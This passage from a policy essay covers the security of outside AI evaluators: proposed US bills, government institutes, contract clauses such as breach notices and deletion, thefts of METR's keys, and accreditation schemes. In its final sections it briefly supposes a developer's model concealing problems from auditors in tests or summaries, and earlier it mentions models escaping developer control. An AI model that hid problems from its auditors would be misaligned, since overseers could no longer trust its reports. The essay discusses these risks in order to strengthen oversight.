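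The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is apparently the bill that three House members presented in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Government evaluators would have some security advantages over private ones. They could use the developer's machines, and the government could require them to hold a security clearance, which a nonprofit can't grant to its own staff. But they would presumably report to an agency, which would hold findings about every major developer in one place, as CISA held the security plans of many chemical plants.

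Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which relies on private evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess companies periodically. The companies could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results. Registration would give the department a chance to check an evaluator's ownership and defences before a developer shared any secrets with the evaluator.

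The same draft would require an evaluator that found certain imminent risks to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. These risks include a model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Such a report would be among the most dangerous documents an evaluator could write, and the rule would put a second copy in a government office. An evaluator should not send it by ordinary email, so the department would need to set up a secure channel before the first report.

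The journalist Shakeel Hashim calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). His objection concerns the government's power to stop a model and doesn't count against registering evaluators, which Congress could combine with stronger powers.

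California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law regulates developers rather than those third parties, so an evaluator's security matters under it mainly as part of the developer's arrangements.

### Government institutes

Government evaluators work under general laws that don't apply to a private nonprofit. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authorisation commits a crime, and federal agencies must follow common information security rules. These laws deter careless or disloyal employees but are less useful against outside intruders.

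The US government has not made fully public the terms on which it protects unreleased models. An executive order in June set up voluntary government reviews of these models. The order aims to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked Trump to release the framework for the reviews and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access.

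The government has good reasons to keep some details secret, such as which security products it uses. But it could safely publish who may see a developer's material, how long the government keeps it and whether other agencies can request copies. Developers could then judge the risk before volunteering a model.

By November, officials at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The article presents this as a threat to the centre's independence. Informal reporting could also threaten security if officials passed on developers' secrets, because it tends to leave fewer records of who has read what. Nothing in the article shows that they did so.

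Britain's AI Security Institute has described how it contains the models it tests, but a developer would also want to know how the institute screens its staff and stores transcripts.

### What evaluators' standards and contracts cover

Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, one of these is "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristics being evaluated. Access, along with the independence and transparency that SecureBio emphasises, makes an evaluation more credible, but an evaluator with all three could still have poor security, for example by keeping its API keys on an exposed personal machine.

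Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, so outsiders can't say with confidence which security clauses are usual. Charnock and colleagues list legal documents that other industries use to govern such access, including non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and agreed rules for testing. A non-disclosure agreement obliges the evaluator to keep information secret, but doesn't by itself specify the security measures needed to protect it.

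European data protection law offers a model for some of the missing detail. An organisation that suffers a breach of personal data generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of it to notify the regulator. A contractor that handles such data must delete or return it when the work ends. Developers and evaluators could adopt similar terms for audit data.

| Clause | Possible term | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
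| Breach notice | The evaluator informs the developer within 24 hours of discovering a suspected theft | The clock starts only when somebody notices |
| Deletion | The evaluator deletes transcripts and confidential documents by a fixed date and confirms it in writing | The developer can't easily verify it, and a thief may already have a copy |
| Access expiry | Accounts close automatically when the test ends | It does nothing about misuse before that date |
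| Named users | Only listed and screened people may use the access | A listed person can lend or sell it |
| Subcontractors | The evaluator obtains consent before a supplier receives sensitive data | Neither side may know about its suppliers' suppliers |

A stricter deadline for breach notices saves little time when the breach is discovered late. If METR needed the full 21 days to discover the theft of its key in March 2026, a clause requiring notice within 72 hours after discovery would have let it wait until day 24 to tell the developer, and a 24-hour clause until day 22. A clause requiring spending alerts could have saved far more time by revealing the theft sooner.

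The parties should also agree on what counts as a breach. METR could not rule out that someone had read the sensitive transcripts in its public database, although it considered this highly unlikely. A contract that requires notice only after confirmed theft might not oblige the evaluator to report such a case. A better clause would require notice of any period in which an unauthorised person could have read the data.

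Deletion requirements should include an exception for records the evaluator may need to defend its findings later, if the developer disputes a result or a regulator asks how the evaluator reached it. The contract could let the evaluator keep these records in a small encrypted archive offline, or have a neutral party hold the archive. A short deletion deadline is reasonable for most other material.

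Access expiry is the easiest of these terms to enforce. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that expire automatically, so nobody has to remember to close them. They report that some outside assessments last more than 20 business days, while others get less than a week before release. A developer can set each account's expiry date to match the length of the assessment.

Charnock and colleagues also suggest escorts, staff screening, on-site rooms where visitors can read documents, and a ban on wireless connections from devices that don't belong to the company. These controls also take up the developer's time. Few of its employees may know how to set them up, and those who do may be busy. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation and following common standards so that the two sides spend less time negotiating.

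Developers should share these duties with evaluators. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) consider how to protect both evaluators and the developer's proprietary data during remote evaluations. A contract can ban the developer from training on the evaluator's tests. The Code of Practice bans this when outsiders test a model after its release, unless those testers give permission.

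### Security as a reason to refuse access

Strict security requirements are justified because an evaluator that loses a key to an unreleased model, or a description of an unfixed flaw, harms the developer and perhaps the public. A serious theft could also lead developers to reduce access for every other evaluator, so an evaluator that wants deeper access has an interest in its competitors' security as well as its own.

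Charnock and colleagues are more optimistic. They call leaks by third parties unlikely, and argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the risks because companies can reduce those risks with methods from other industries. Their paper appeared in January 2026, before the two attacks on METR and the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview. Trusting an evaluator's staff isn't enough, because an evaluator can lose data without leaking it deliberately. But the METR attacks don't refute the paper's argument, since simple measures would have prevented most of the damage.

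If every evaluator had to meet a standard that would stop a state, such as SL4, before seeing anything sensitive, developers would have few or no outsiders to choose from. The requirement would exclude the people most able to recognise some dangers, such as a handful of virologists at a university.

Governments may also exclude foreign evaluators, however good their security is. In June, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict Mythos and Fable 5 to US citizens. The order's wording would have excluded a British tester with excellent security while still allowing access to an American contractor who lent a login to friends. Nationality can be relevant to espionage because a government can put pressure on its own citizens, but a test based only on nationality excludes allies and leaves many insiders in place.

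Clear public examples of a developer using security as a pretext to refuse an evaluator whose findings it feared are hard to find. Anthropic has not explained why the UK institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before release, so that case doesn't establish its motives. Outsiders would struggle to recognise a pretext anyway, because a developer can say that explaining its objection would expose confidential details of its defences.

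Comparing how a developer treats its other contractors can help show whether it rejected an evaluator for security reasons. Anthropic let data-labelling contractors use models without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. If a developer gave contractors that much access but rejected a safety evaluator with better defences, it would struggle to justify the rejection on security grounds. Evaluators rarely know the terms that other contractors receive, but a regulator could ask the developer for them.

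Political disputes make the term "trusted evaluator" harder to define. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risks. Those ties may be relevant to whether an evaluator is impartial, but not to whether its laptops are secure. A developer should assess bias and security separately, because otherwise an evaluator could fail a security check over its opinions.

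### Tiers, public funding and shared facilities

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with tiered certificates and endorsements for particular specialisms. A basic certificate might cover tests of released models, and a higher one could cover unreleased models or details of their training. A small group could start with the basic certificate and avoid paying for defences its work didn't require. The tiers would work best if they were based on the material an evaluator receives, because a short conversation about a secret training method may need more protection than a thousand ordinary test results.

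They also want an "auditor of auditors", like the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The new body would write standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and settle disputes about access. A developer would have to accept a certificate as sufficient for the corresponding tier or give the new body a specific reason for refusing. The new body could hear confidential evidence that the developer would not share with the evaluator.

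Such a board would itself attract spies, because to decide whether evaluators were secure it would collect the results of simulated attacks and lists of weaknesses from the whole industry. An intruder could use this material to choose the easiest evaluator to attack. The board could reduce the danger by inspecting it at each evaluator's office and keeping only a short conclusion.

Accreditation doesn't fund defences. Brundage and colleagues ask AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund checks on the quality of audits, and urge research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Public funding for security could also reduce that dependence. If ten evaluators equally split the cost of a security team that cost $1.5 million a year, each would pay $150,000 a year. A government could cover that without funding the evaluations themselves,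 and would then have less influence over the findings than if it funded both.

Alternatively, a levy could require developers to pay into a common fund rather than to an evaluator they choose. Developers would then pay for security but could not withdraw the money from an evaluator they disliked. Someone would still have to decide whether foreign evaluators could apply, and an American government might be reluctant to pay for the defences of a British or Singaporean institute.

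Small evaluators can also avoid handling the most sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia to combine different kinds of expertise, and the same arrangements could help with security. A university biology group could write the questions, and a better-protected evaluator could put them to the unreleased model in its own facility, where the biologists would come to read and grade the answers. The biologists would need to trust the host with their questions and might lose some freedom to follow up on unexpected answers, but they would not need to protect an API key or a set of transcripts.

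A developer could show certain documents to only a few members of an audit team, on its own premises and under a stricter non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive even for those members. The auditors would then have to trust the summary, so they should choose the questions and have some way to check the answers against the originals. If the developer's own model wrote the summary, a model that concealed problems in tests might also conceal them in the summary.

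A shared facility needs similar rules about who is in charge. If a developer runs it, the developer can decide which evaluators to admit, and may again cite security to keep someone out. A facility run by several evaluators or a public body would avoid this, but developers would want a say in its defences before they connected an unreleased model. They could agree to a published list of security conditions and let the operator admit anyone who met them.
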